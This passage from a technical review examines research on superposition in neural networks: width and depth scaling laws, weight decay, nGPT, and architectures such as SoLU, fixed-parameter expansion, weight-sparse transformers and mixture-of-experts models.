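Arranging the directions carefully does not help much. Among ν vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, at least one pair must have an overlap of at least

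√((ν − m)/(m(ν − 1))),

which approaches 1/√m when there are many more vectors than dimensions. Doubling the width therefore halves the squared overlaps, and with them the loss. Liu and colleagues argue that the ReLU and the offsets do not change this rate.

The rule has a limit, because at most about m²/2 vectors can be arranged so that every pair has the same small overlap. In the trained networks, roughly that many of the most frequent features had small overlaps with one another, while the rarer ones were more crowded. If the frequencies fall steeply enough, the crowded features determine how the loss changes with width. In its experiments, the group found that the loss was roughly proportional to 1/m raised to the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1). They could explain the two extremes of this relationship but did not derive it.

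| Frequency exponent α | Loss left after doubling the width, weak superposition | Loss left after doubling the width, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

In the larger networks with strong superposition, the exponent was 1.01 ± 0.05 when feature frequencies fell exponentially, 1.0 ± 0.1 when they followed a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 when they fell linearly. At any given width, networks with stronger superposition had a lower loss. Having more features active at once raised the loss proportionally but did not change the exponent.

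### The comparison with language models

Language is a useful test case because the two regimes predict very different effects of width on loss. Token frequencies follow a power law with α close to 1. With 50,000 tokens as the features, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would remove about 18% of the loss under weak superposition and half under strong superposition.

Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its vector from the language-model head, the final matrix that turns the model's internal state into a score for every token. No token's vector had shrunk to zero, so by this measure the models were in strong superposition. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, but the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

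They then measured each model's loss on four text collections and fitted one width exponent to all the results. The fit included a separate constant for each combination of model family and text collection, to account for loss that widening would not remove, such as that from the inherent unpredictability of language. The fitted exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04.

They also used published results from Chinchilla, DeepMind's study of how to divide computation between model size and training data. The Chinchilla loss falls in inverse proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grew as the width to the power 2.52. Multiplying the two exponents gives a width exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

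The toy model minimizes squared error, whereas language models minimize cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving the correct next token a low probability. Liu and colleagues argue that this difference does not affect the comparison because, when the overlaps are small, the leading width-dependent part of the cross-entropy is also a sum of squared overlaps.

### Other explanations for the same exponent

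The exponents are close to 1 and far from what weak superposition would give, which supports the theory. But Shi and colleagues object that the measurements cover only the language-model head, so they do not show what makes the loss fall in the whole network. The analysis left out the intermediate layers, where one would expect the more abstract features. Even in the head, the evidence is indirect. Random directions would also have squared overlaps averaging 1/m, so finding that average does not show that overlap causes the loss.

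Liu and colleagues discuss some other mechanisms that also produce a 1/m law. In one earlier model, many parameters do the same job with independent noise, and a wider network averages more of the noise away. A similar argument applies to very large networks trained on a fixed dataset. Liu and colleagues argue that these explanations suit networks with spare capacity, whereas language models have far more features than dimensions.

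Models also usually get deeper as they get wider, so some of the improvement that the fit assigns to width may come from the extra layers. A transformer's parameter count is roughly proportional to its depth times the square of its width. If the Chinchilla models' parameter count grew as the width to the power 2.52, their depth must have grown roughly as the square root of the width.

Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes when researchers alter the width or the feature statistics. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues altered superposition but studied training time instead of width. They analysed a small "student" network learning to imitate a "teacher". Without superposition, the student learned features one after another, at a pace that depended on the data. With superposition, the training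 curves took a common form. This suggests that interference affects learning more broadly, but it does not test the 1/m law.

### The advice to encourage superposition

Under a 1/m law, halving the part of the loss that comes from limited width requires doubling the width, which takes about four times the parameters at the same depth. Liu and colleagues concluded that widening models was becoming an inefficient way to improve them. They suggested encouraging superposition so that smaller models could match larger ones, and reconsidering weight decay, which they expected to suppress superposition.

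In Liu and colleagues' own measurements, the open models already appeared to be in strong superposition without any weight growth, which raises a problem for this advice. They did not study why, though they suspected that the cross-entropy loss was partly responsible. If every token already has a direction of substantial length, it is unclear how much more superposition a developer could add, or how much it would help. The paper's experiments used toy models and existing language models, so they did not test the advice on a newly trained language model.

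### nGPT as the supporting example

The main example in favour of the advice is *nGPT* (Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024), a modified transformer from NVIDIA. It rescales the vectors that make up its weight matrices to length 1 after every training step, and keeps its internal vector at length 1 as it passes through the layers. All these vectors then lie on a hypersphere, the equivalent of a sphere's surface in many dimensions. Each block outputs a new point on the hypersphere, and the model moves its internal vector part of the way towards that point.

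Liu and colleagues interpret this as similar to weight growth, since both methods stop directions from shrinking. But they proposed this explanation after nGPT came out in October 2024, and its designers had given other reasons for the method. They wanted to unify earlier findings about normalization, and cited growing evidence that representations on a hypersphere make training more stable, separate embeddings better and improve performance on downstream tasks. Normalizing also turns dot products into cosine similarities, which lie between −1 and 1, and makes weight decay unnecessary. A follow-up paper, *Training nGPT* (Loshchilov and Ginsburg, 2026), traces the design to "a first-principles view of the hypersphere" and to an earlier attempt to control the size of a transformer's weights.

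It could still explain nGPT's performance. With one billion parameters and a context of 4,000 tokens, nGPT needed 20,000 training steps to reach the loss that an ordinary transformer reached in 200,000. Each step took 80% longer, so training was between five and six times faster. In the 2026 study, a model with 30 billion total parameters needed about half as many training tokens as an unnormalized model with the same architecture. That comparison covers a whole training recipe, including a modified optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), and Loshchilov and Ginsburg lacked the compute to test every component separately.

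Normalization keeps directions long, but it also ties the size of each update more closely to the learning rate and removes the need to tune weight decay together with that rate. Any of these changes could speed up training. To support the superposition account, researchers would need to measure superposition in nGPT and in a matched ordinary transformer, then show that the difference accounts for the faster training.

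### Experiments on weight decay

Other researchers have found that the effect of changing weight decay in language models depends on whether the training data is repeated. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on models with one billion parameters. When ordinary next-token models saw 96 billion different tokens once each, weight decay brought no benefit and slowed training. When they saw one billion tokens 96 times, removing weight decay made both the loss and the benchmark scores much worse. Repeated data encourages a model to memorize its training text, and weight decay counteracts this.

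Loss at the end of pretraining is also an incomplete measure of a model's quality. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* that models pretrained with more weight decay gained more from later finetuning. Some of them did worse than the comparison models after pretraining but better after finetuning. Liu and colleagues had themselves warned against judging models by pretraining loss alone.

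The advice to drop weight decay therefore has some support for models that see each token once and need no further training, but most developers do train their models further. The experiments also give no reason to think that superposition causes the difference, since weight decay also affects overfitting and the attention matrices.

### Why the 1/m law does not give a width

If the loss always falls as the model gets wider, the best width is the largest the developer can afford. The practical problem is how to divide a fixed number of parameters between width and depth. Doubling the width quadruples the parameters in each layer, so the model can have only a quarter as many layers.

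Liu and colleagues divided the part of the loss that depends on model size into two terms, one for width and one for depth. The width term covers imperfect representation and falls as 1/m. The depth term covers imperfect processing of those representations, and they could not estimate it because their toy model has no transformer layers. They wrote that they could not predict the best relation between width and depth without knowing this term. They noted that models between 70 and 700 billion parameters had grown mainly by adding layers, so they expected the depth term to matter more at that scale.

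### How the loss depends on depth

The same three researchers and a new collaborator, Sara Kangaslahti, took up this gap in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026). They considered three ways extra layers might help. Layers could build increasingly abstract features on top of one another. They could take small steps along a smooth path towards the answer, with more layers allowing finer steps. Or they could all make much the same correction, each with its own error, so that the errors partly cancel.

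The group first measured how far each layer of Pythia-410M turned the model's internal vector. For 99.6% of tokens, the middle layers all turned it by similarly small angles. Most of the exceptions appeared to be the first tokens of documents. In deeper Pythia models, each layer turned the vector less, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. If the layers were building a hierarchy, a deeper model should instead repeat the early layers of a shallower one and then add new stages, so the group ruled out a hierarchy for most layers.

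To separate the other two possibilities, they trained toy networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network with 128. When all the layers of the larger network were identical, which produces a smooth path, the loss eventually fell as the inverse cube of the depth. When its layers had independent random weights, the loss fell in inverse proportion to the depth. Averaging would produce this second result, because if ℓ layers each contribute an independent error of size 1/ℓ, the total error is typically 1/√ℓ, and a loss that depends on the square of the error falls as 1/ℓ.

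Language models looked more like the second case, because successive layers' updates were only weakly related. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues refitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla models with separate terms for width, depth and data, and found a depth exponent of 1.2 ± 0.3 and a width exponent of 0.98 ± 0.08. This refit partly answers the worry that the earlier fits confused width with depth, but it does not show that superposition causes the width term. The group also accepts that another mechanism could produce the same dependence on depth.

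If the loss falls as 1/m and as 1/ℓ, the best width for a given number of parameters is proportional to the depth. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues recommend scaling width and depth together, and note that existing models approximately do so. More ambitiously, they suggest finding architectures whose layers build on one another instead of repeating similar work.

*Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling from Nonlinearity in Attention* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates the source of this averaging. The researchers trained small attention models on an artificial task in which the model had to find the two examples in its context most similar to a query and average their labels. With linear attention, extra layers stopped helping after one or two. With softmax attention, the nonlinear kind that language models use, the avoidable loss fell in inverse proportion to depth for every type of data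 they tried. Softmax let each layer concentrate on the relevant examples, and the model in effect averaged predictions, one from each layer.

That averaging depends partly on the simplification that the model's representation of the context stayed the same from layer to layer. The researchers report similar signs of inverse-depth scaling in more realistic versions. They made the internal vectors wide enough to avoid a shortage of dimensions, so the experiment supports the depth term but doesn't show how to trade depth against width.

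### Fixed exponents and adjustable coefficients

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined the results for width and depth with one for training time:

L = a/τ^(1/3) + b/m + c/ℓ + L₀

Here τ is the amount of training, measured as the learning rate summed over all steps, and L₀ is the loss that no model can avoid. They argue that general mechanisms set the three exponents, whatever the details of the data and architecture. Those details affect the coefficients a, b and c, so developers should look to the coefficients for near-term improvements. Halving b, for example, would lower the loss as much as doubling the width.

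The formula implies that, when computation is divided optimally between model size and data, the avoidable loss falls as computation to the power one sixth. Halving that loss would therefore take 64 times the computation. Liu and Gore present the argument as a hypothesis that needs more verification. On the rival view, the exponents depend on power laws in the training data, so changing the data could change them. Liu and Gore suggest that both accounts may be right, at different stages of training.

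The formula does give an optimal shape. At a fixed number of parameters, making a model 1% wider requires about 2% fewer layers. The width term b/m falls by 1% and the depth term c/ℓ rises by 2%, so the two changes balance when b/m is twice c/ℓ. This gives

m/ℓ = b/(2c).

For the coefficients that fit the Chinchilla data, the best ratio is about 64 dimensions per layer. A model with 4,096 dimensions would have 64 layers and about 13 billion parameters, by the usual approximation of 12m²ℓ.

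However, Liu and Gore estimate that any ratio of width to depth between about 20 and 180 raises the avoidable loss by less than 5%. At 13 billion parameters, that range runs from about 2,800 dimensions and 139 layers to 5,800 dimensions and 32 layers. Within it, a developer could reasonably choose the shape for other reasons, such as speed on the available hardware.

Superposition theory supplies only the form of the width term, while b and c come from fitting the losses of models already trained at many widths and depths. A developer with those results could find a good shape without the theory, so the theory would help mainly in extrapolating to larger models. The estimated coefficients also differ between model families, although the uncertainties are large.

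Liu and Gore compared their predicted optimal width-to-depth ratio with those of the Chinchilla, Pythia, GPT-3 and Farseer model families. All four cluster near the predicted optimum, and Farseer keeps width exactly proportional to depth. The theory did not influence these designs, since GPT-3, Chinchilla and Pythia are older than the 2025 paper, and Liu and Gore describe Farseer as independently designed. They call the agreement unsurprising because developers had probably tried different ratios.

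### A different ratio in small models

Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested model shape directly in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, and they cite the 1/m result from superposition research as part of their motivation. They trained language models in 152 configurations at twelve sizes, from 0.3 to 50 million parameters, varying depth and width while keeping the number of parameters almost constant within each size.

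For each model, they calculated a quantity F, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input and how much the responses to different changes overlap. They call this overlap "gradient superposition". Despite the name, F does not count features, and a high F does not mean that a layer is in superposition.

A simpler problem gives a reason to expect F to track the loss. When a linear model fits noise along directions that its training data barely constrain, it acquires large coefficients, which increase both its error on new data and its sensitivity to the input. Sun and colleagues proved that the same noise term appears in the error and the sensitivity. In a toy network from earlier superposition research, the loss and F peaked at the same amount of training data.

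Among the language models with 10 to 50 million parameters, shapes with a lower loss tended to have a lower F, with correlations of at least 0.95 at each size. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters, the correlations were slightly negative. F is of limited use for choosing a shape, since one can measure it only after training, when the loss is known too. Across the best models, one from each size, the number of parameters alone predicted the loss better than F did.

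The best depth rose from 6 layers at 0.3 million parameters to 20 at 10 million and 40 at 50 million. The preferred depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46 and the width as the power 0.27, whereas under the proportional rule both would grow as the power one third. By the usual approximation, a 40-layer model with 50 million parameters has around 320 dimensions, or about 8 per layer instead of the rule's 64.

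The disagreement may come from the scale and set-up of the experiments. These models were tiny by current standards, read text one byte at a time and used unusually small attention heads. The amount of training data also changed with model size, and the training settings were not tuned separately for the deeper models. Sun and colleagues do not offer their result as a rule for large-scale pretraining. A developer choosing the shape of a large model therefore has reason to run trials at several sizes before relying on either exponent.

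## Networks redesigned to reduce interference between features

Liu and colleagues advised developers to encourage superposition. Other researchers have instead redesigned networks so that features interfere less, either to raise accuracy or to make the networks easier to understand. None of the designs in this section is a mixture of experts.

### Spreading the same weights over more neurons

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of spreading the same number of nonzero weights over more neurons. The group includes Micah Adler and Nir Shavit, who proved the lower bounds on computing in superposition. It acknowledges the influence of interpretability research, describing its method as "using motivations from interpretability to guide architecture design".

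The method, fixed-parameter expansion, starts with a small network in which every hidden neuron receives every input. After 25 passes through the training data, it replaces each neuron with α sub-neurons and divides the original neuron's input weights among them without overlap, so the number of neurons grows while the number of input weights stays the same. Each sub-neuron also gets a copy of the original neuron's offset and output weights. These copies add parameters, so the method sets the smallest weights in both layers to zero until the number of nonzero parameters returns to its original value.

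For example, a network with 512 inputs, 8 neurons and 100 outputs has 4,096 input weights and 800 output weights. Splitting each neuron in two gives 16 neurons with 256 inputs each. The number of input weights stays at 4,096, but the number of output weights doubles to 1,600, so the 800 smallest weights in the network must be removed to keep the total unchanged.

The split changes what the network computes, because applying a ReLU to two partial sums is different from applying it to the total. Another 25 passes of training let the network adapt. The unsplit comparison network gets the same extra training.

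### Why splitting should reduce interference

Kong and colleagues explain the idea with a logic task. In one version, 32 yes-or-no inputs form eight groups of four, called clauses, and the correct answer is "yes" if all four inputs in at least one clause are on. Each clause counts as a feature. A neuron can detect a clause by itself only if it receives all of that clause's inputs. If it receives all the inputs of two clauses, training may pull its weights in conflicting directions, so the researchers count this overlap as a collision.

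In the original network, every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. Now suppose each sub-neuron receives a random 1/α of the inputs. The chance that it receives all k inputs of a given clause is about 1/α^k, and the chance that it receives all the inputs of two given clauses is about 1/α^(2k). There are α times as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions changes by a factor of

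α × α^(−2k) = α^(−(2k−1)).

With α = 2 and four inputs per clause, this is 1/128.

Splitting also makes it less likely that any neuron receives a whole clause. To cover all C clauses with a probability of at least 1 − ε, the original network needs more than

α^(k−1) ln(C/ε)

neurons. For eight clauses and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to about 41 neurons. The largest gains in the experiments came from networks with eight neurons or fewer, where this guarantee does not hold.

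### Results on the logic task

In one illustration, a network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy on the eight-clause task, where guessing would give 50%. Splitting each neuron in two at random raised accuracy to 88.7%, while splitting the neurons so that the four inputs of each clause stayed together raised it to 99.4%.

The number of collisions alone does not explain these figures. The original network has 8 × 28 = 224 collisions. The clause-aware split gives each of the 16 sub-neurons four whole clauses, and so six pairs of clauses, which makes 96 collisions. The random split leaves fewer than two collisions on average but was less accurate than the clause-aware split, probably because of coverage. Under the clause-aware split, eight sub-neurons receive all the inputs of any given clause, compared with an average of about one under the random split.

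The group also measured interference in the trained weights, using the average cosine similarity between neurons' weight vectors. In a separate set of runs on the eight-clause task, this fell from 0.29 to 0.17 with random splitting and to 0.15 with clause-aware splitting. As the researchers varied the number of neurons, larger reductions in interference went with larger gains in accuracy. But some of the reduction is automatic, because sub-neurons split from the same neuron share no inputs, which keeps their weight vectors at right angles whatever they learn.

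### Results on images, and the controls

For most of the image experiments, Kong and colleagues used CLIP, an existing image model, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and trained only a small classifier on those numbers. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-100, a collection of pictures in 100 categories. The control network had the same number of sub-neurons and nonzero weights, but each sub-neuron drew its inputs independently, so some inputs went to several sub-neurons from the same original neuron and others to none.

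| Neurons before splitting | Unsplit network | Control with overlapping inputs | Fixed-parameter expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 51.0% | 50.9% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 64.8% | 65.8% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 71.8% | 72.8% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 76.0% | 77.1% |
| 64 | 78.6% | 78.1% | 78.8% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.1% | 79.4% |

The figures for the control support a weaker conclusion than Kong and colleagues draw from it. They attribute the gains to separating the inputs, and so reducing collisions, rather than to extra width alone. The control did as well as the full method with four neurons, kept 7 of the 8 points gained with eight, and kept about two thirds of the gain with 16. Separating the inputs added roughly one point at 8, 16 and 32 neurons, and less in wider networks.

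The control also cannot separate the effect of interference from that of width. Under the group's own collision argument, in which inputs are drawn independently and may overlap, the control should also have far fewer collisions. A decisive test would compare networks that have the same width, number of weights and coverage, and differ only in how much their features interfere.

Another control used DropConnect, an older technique that masks a random set of weights at each training step and uses all of them after training. It did slightly worse than the unsplit network at every width, so random masking during training does not explain the gains.

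The gains were smaller where the original network was already wide enough. On a set of 100 ImageNet categories, splitting raised accuracy from 38.5% to 60.3% with three neurons per layer, but only from 88.6% to 89.2% with 16. A five-layer network on the full set of 1,000 categories gained at most 1.3 percentage points. In some experiments where the image-processing layers trained together with the classifier, the narrowest unsplit networks stayed at 1% accuracy, no better than guessing. Splits designed to keep related inputs together raised their accuracy to 22–42%, and random splits to 4–27%. Some of the largest gains may therefore come from cases where the unsplit network failed to train.

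Varying the number of categories at a fixed width gives better support for the superposition account. With ten neurons, random splitting added 0.8 points for 40 categories and 5.9 points for 100. With 25 neurons, it added 0.2 and 0.9 points. The theory predicts this pattern because more categories should mean more features sharing the same neurons. However, the number of categories is only a rough proxy for the number of features.

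The expanded network may not run as fast as the original. It has the same number of nonzero weights to store, plus a small record of their positions, but it produces more activations. Kong and colleagues showed that the method works almost as well with a regular pattern of zeros that NVIDIA chips can exploit. They reported no measured speed-up, did not test the method on transformers, and call it a proof of concept.

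The basic design also has a precedent outside superposition research. Kong and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari, *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, which used random masks to vary width. It appeared two years before the toy models, so engineers could have arrived at wide, sparse layers without them. The new elements in Kong and colleagues' design are splitting a partly trained network and dividing each neuron's inputs so that none overlap.

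### A block design for small vision models

*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers small enough for phones and sensors. In the MobileNet family, later versions are better at larger sizes but not at the smallest. MobileNetV1 reaches 63.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 1.3 million parameters, while MobileNetV3 reaches 58% with 1.6 million. Hollard and colleagues suspected that the later designs depend on interference, which works badly in very small networks.

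To test this, they tried to suppress superposition and measured the effect on accuracy. They used an activation function called the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger numbers. SoLU multiplies each number by its softmax share, which leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 1) into (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). It therefore preserves a signal concentrated in one dimension and weakens one spread over several, such as a feature in superposition.

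Hollard and colleagues put several types of block into the same overall network and added SoLU at the end of each block. They worked mostly with CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. MobileNetV2 and V3 blocks first increase the number of channels (the dimensions at each point of the image) and then filter each channel separately. With SoLU, these networks lost nearly 50% of their accuracy. ConvNeXt, which filters the channels before increasing their number, lost about 1%.

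Normalization, which rescales activations between layers, also mattered. A third design, MobileNeXt, lost 42% with batch normalization, which uses statistics from many images, and 4% with layer normalization, which treats each image separately. But the MobileNet block still lost 17% with layer normalization.

The group combined these lessons in a new block called NoDepth. It filters the original number of channels, uses layer normalization, and carries all the channels from the first expansion forward through a bypass. On ImageNet, it roughly matched MobileNetV1 at the smallest sizes and did better than MobileNetV2 and V3 as it grew. The group designed the block from its interference experiments, so the influence of superposition research is again traceable. But the block needs many rearrangements of its data, which makes it inefficient to run, and the researchers present it as a proof of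 concept.

It is less certain that reduced interference explains the results. A drop in accuracy shows that a network is sensitive to SoLU, but that sensitivity could have other causes. Before the researchers added SoLU, most feature directions in MobileNetV3 were nearly perpendicular to one another, which is surprising if the design depends on interference. The NoDepth block also changes several things at once. MobileNetV1 and ConvNeXt are older than the toy models, so the researchers' explanation of why they work came after the fact.

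### SoLU and the attempt to design superposition away

Anthropic introduced SoLU in June 2022, three months before it published the toy models. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) designed it to make neurons easier to interpret by discouraging superposition. Superposition was already a hypothesis in the field, so the design can be traced to that hypothesis but not to the toy-model results.

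Used alone, SoLU made neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed only as well as ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and this gap grew with model size. Adding layer normalization after SoLU removed the gap. Models with up to 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size, and training slowed by less than 1%.

Evaluators judged the interpretability of 600 neurons, spending one or two minutes on each without knowing which model it came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model, it rose from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons from each version, that difference is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance.

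The layer normalization added after SoLU to restore performance also seems to have restored superposition. When activations are weak overall, it scales them back up, so features that SoLU has suppressed can still reach the next layer. Elhage and colleagues found signs of this by comparing activations before and after normalization. For one neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words after normalization. They concluded that SoLU might make some features easier to find while hiding others. The same problem affects the vision experiments, because Hollard and colleagues also put layer normalization after SoLU.

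In a later note, the Anthropic researchers were more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations may be a poor guide to its weaker ones. By 2023 the company had given up on redesigning networks to reduce interference. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

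They explain the result with a single neuron that can only be on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each determines a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average cross-entropy loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and is on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

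Bricken and colleagues concluded that architectural changes cannot make language models fully monosemantic, because they are trained with a cross-entropy loss. They used sparse autoencoders instead, which leave the model's design unchanged. Their argument does not rule out designs that only reduce polysemanticity, and OpenAI later pursued such a design.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero. They cite the toy-model paper for the hypothesis that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, sparser one whose computations are untangled. They aimed to train something closer to that sparse network directly, so the toy-model paper's influence is traceable here too.

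"Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits" describes a training method that keeps only the largest weights in each matrix after each step and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number kept, down to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many dimensions.

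The researchers trained the models on Python code. To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task below a target. The part that remained is called a circuit. The circuits in weight-sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

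Some of these circuits are small enough to describe completely. The circuit that closes strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. Ten layers later, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Removing such circuits while leaving everything else in place sharply reduced performance on the tasks.

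The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect networks with irregularly placed zeros ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. They also had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also represented other concepts.

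One of their results bears on fixed-parameter expansion. When they widened a model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, both its loss and its interpretability improved. This suggests that spreading weights over more neurons can help transformers too, at least when they are already very sparse. The result does not show that a sparse transformer can compete with an ordinary one using the same amount of compute.

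To learn about ordinary models, the group also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when to end a line of code with a colon. Weight sparsity serves here as a research tool and doesn't change the design of the model that people would run.

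In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see the return of superposition through layer normalization in SoLU models as a reason to constrain the whole network, as weight-sparse training does. They still list compute requirements and scale as unsolved problems.

### Scale and uptake

Later research has used both of the designs aimed at interpretability to study networks, not to build products. Hollard and colleagues used SoLU to probe vision models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines a weight-sparse coding model of the kind Gao and colleagues developed, and a separate pair of sparse and ordinary models. It reports that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in the sparse models can be interpreted one by one, which is not true of ordinary models.

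| Design | Aim | Largest scale tested | Use in later research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-parameter expansion | Accuracy | Classifiers with 128 neurons before splitting | None reported by its designers |
| NoDepth block | Accuracy | Small ImageNet classifiers | None reported by its designers |
| SoLU | Interpretability | Language model with 50 billion parameters | Probe for interference in vision models |
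| Weight-sparse transformers | Interpretability | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Study of individual weights |

SoLU is the only one of these designs that its creators tested on a large language model, and it brought little measurable benefit at that size. The two designs that improved accuracy did so in networks far smaller than a language model.

### Methods that share only the name

*MIMONets* (Menet, Hersche and colleagues, 2023) uses "superposition" to mean processing several inputs at once, which is unrelated to how many features a layer represents. The network multiplies or otherwise combines each input with its own random key, adds the results, and processes the sum in a single pass. It then uses a matching set of keys to separate the outputs. Image classifiers built this way ran about two to four times faster than an ordinary network, with accuracy between 3.2 points lower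 and 0.7 points higher.

The mathematics overlaps with that of the toy models, because random keys in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles and the inputs interfere slightly. But Menet and colleagues trace their method to vector-symbolic architectures, which are older techniques for combining several items in one list of numbers. They chose to superpose whole inputs to save computation, whereas the toy models learned to superpose features within each input.

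In "token superposition" pretraining, the word also refers to combining inputs, in this case several tokens of text. Even if such a method sped up training, that would not be evidence that the toy models had influenced the design of a network's layers.

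## Mixture-of-experts models and superposition

Weight-sparse transformers reduce interference, but they take far more computation than ordinary models of similar ability. A mixture-of-experts model can have more neurons without a proportional increase in computation, because it skips most of them for any one token. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues therefore used these models as an example of how a network might avoid superposition and remain competitive.

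### The 2022 argument

The name of a little-known person may appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. In an ordinary transformer, a neuron dedicated to that name would still use the same amount of computation on every token. Superposition avoids this waste by having the neuron represent several rare features. Elhage and colleagues described this as exploiting a gap between how often neurons are active and how often the underlying features are.

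A mixture of experts exploits the same gap by running only some of its neurons on each token. Neurons for German text, for example, need not run on French text. If a tenth of the neurons run on each token, the model can have ten times as many neurons as a dense model for about the same computation.

Elhage and colleagues considered the extreme case of a model that uses computation only for active neurons. Suppose one neuron serves three unrelated features, each present in 1% of tokens. The neuron is active about 3% of the time. Three dedicated neurons would each be active 1% of the time, so they would need the same total computation, and the features would not interfere with each other. Superposition would therefore not reduce computation in such a model. The group's preliminary calculations supported this, although superposition became almost as good as dedicated neurons in the limit.

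Real mixture-of-experts models fall short of this ideal because they must switch neurons on and off in blocks. The group did not know how far engineers could develop the approach, and concluded only that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than ordinary models.

They also did not think the argument changed the case for mixtures of experts as a route to more capable models, which researchers had already studied well. If anything, they suggested, superposition could explain why these models had been less effective than expected. An ordinary model that already packs rare features into shared neurons gains less from extra neurons.

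That disappointment did not last. *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on the benchmarking site Artificial Analysis were all mixtures of experts. Their success does not refute the prediction about superposition. Researchers have since tested that prediction in toy networks and in trained language models.

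### A toy mixture of experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, turned the 2022 network into a mixture. Each expert e is a small copy of that network, with its own matrix Wᵉ, offsets bᵉ and m hidden dimensions. A router scores the experts for each input x and sends x to the k experts with the highest scores. Each selected expert rebuilds the input as

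x̂ᵉ = ReLU((Wᵉ)ᵀWᵉx + bᵉ),

and the output is an average of these versions, weighted by the router's scores.

To measure superposition, the group estimated the number of features per dimension. A represented feature has a direction of length about 1, so the sum of the squared weights, ‖Wᵉ‖², roughly counts the features in an expert. The measure for the whole mixture is

(1/k) Σₑ pₑ‖Wᵉ‖²/m,

where pₑ reflects how much the router uses expert e. A value above 1 indicates superposition.

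The group compared an ordinary network of 20 dimensions with three mixtures that also had 20 dimensions in total, using 100 equally important features. The first mixture had 4 experts of five dimensions each and activated 1 per input, the second had 10 experts of two dimensions and activated 2, and the third had 20 experts of one dimension and activated 5. The ordinary network had the most features per dimension. The mixtures tended to stay near one feature per dimension, and this ratio fell as the number of experts rose.

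The ordinary network also had lower loss at every level of feature sparsity, by about 0.03 to 0.08, though the gap narrowed with more experts. This does not support the abstract's suggestion that mixtures may be more interpretable "without sacrificing performance", at least for models of equal total size. The mixtures used only 20–25% of their experts on each input, so a comparison at equal computation would have favoured them more.

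Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that expert sparsity describes these models better than feature sparsity does. The first comparison gives little support for this, because superposition fell steadily across the three mixtures while the share of active experts was 25%, 20% and 25%. The number or size of the experts is a more likely cause of the decline.

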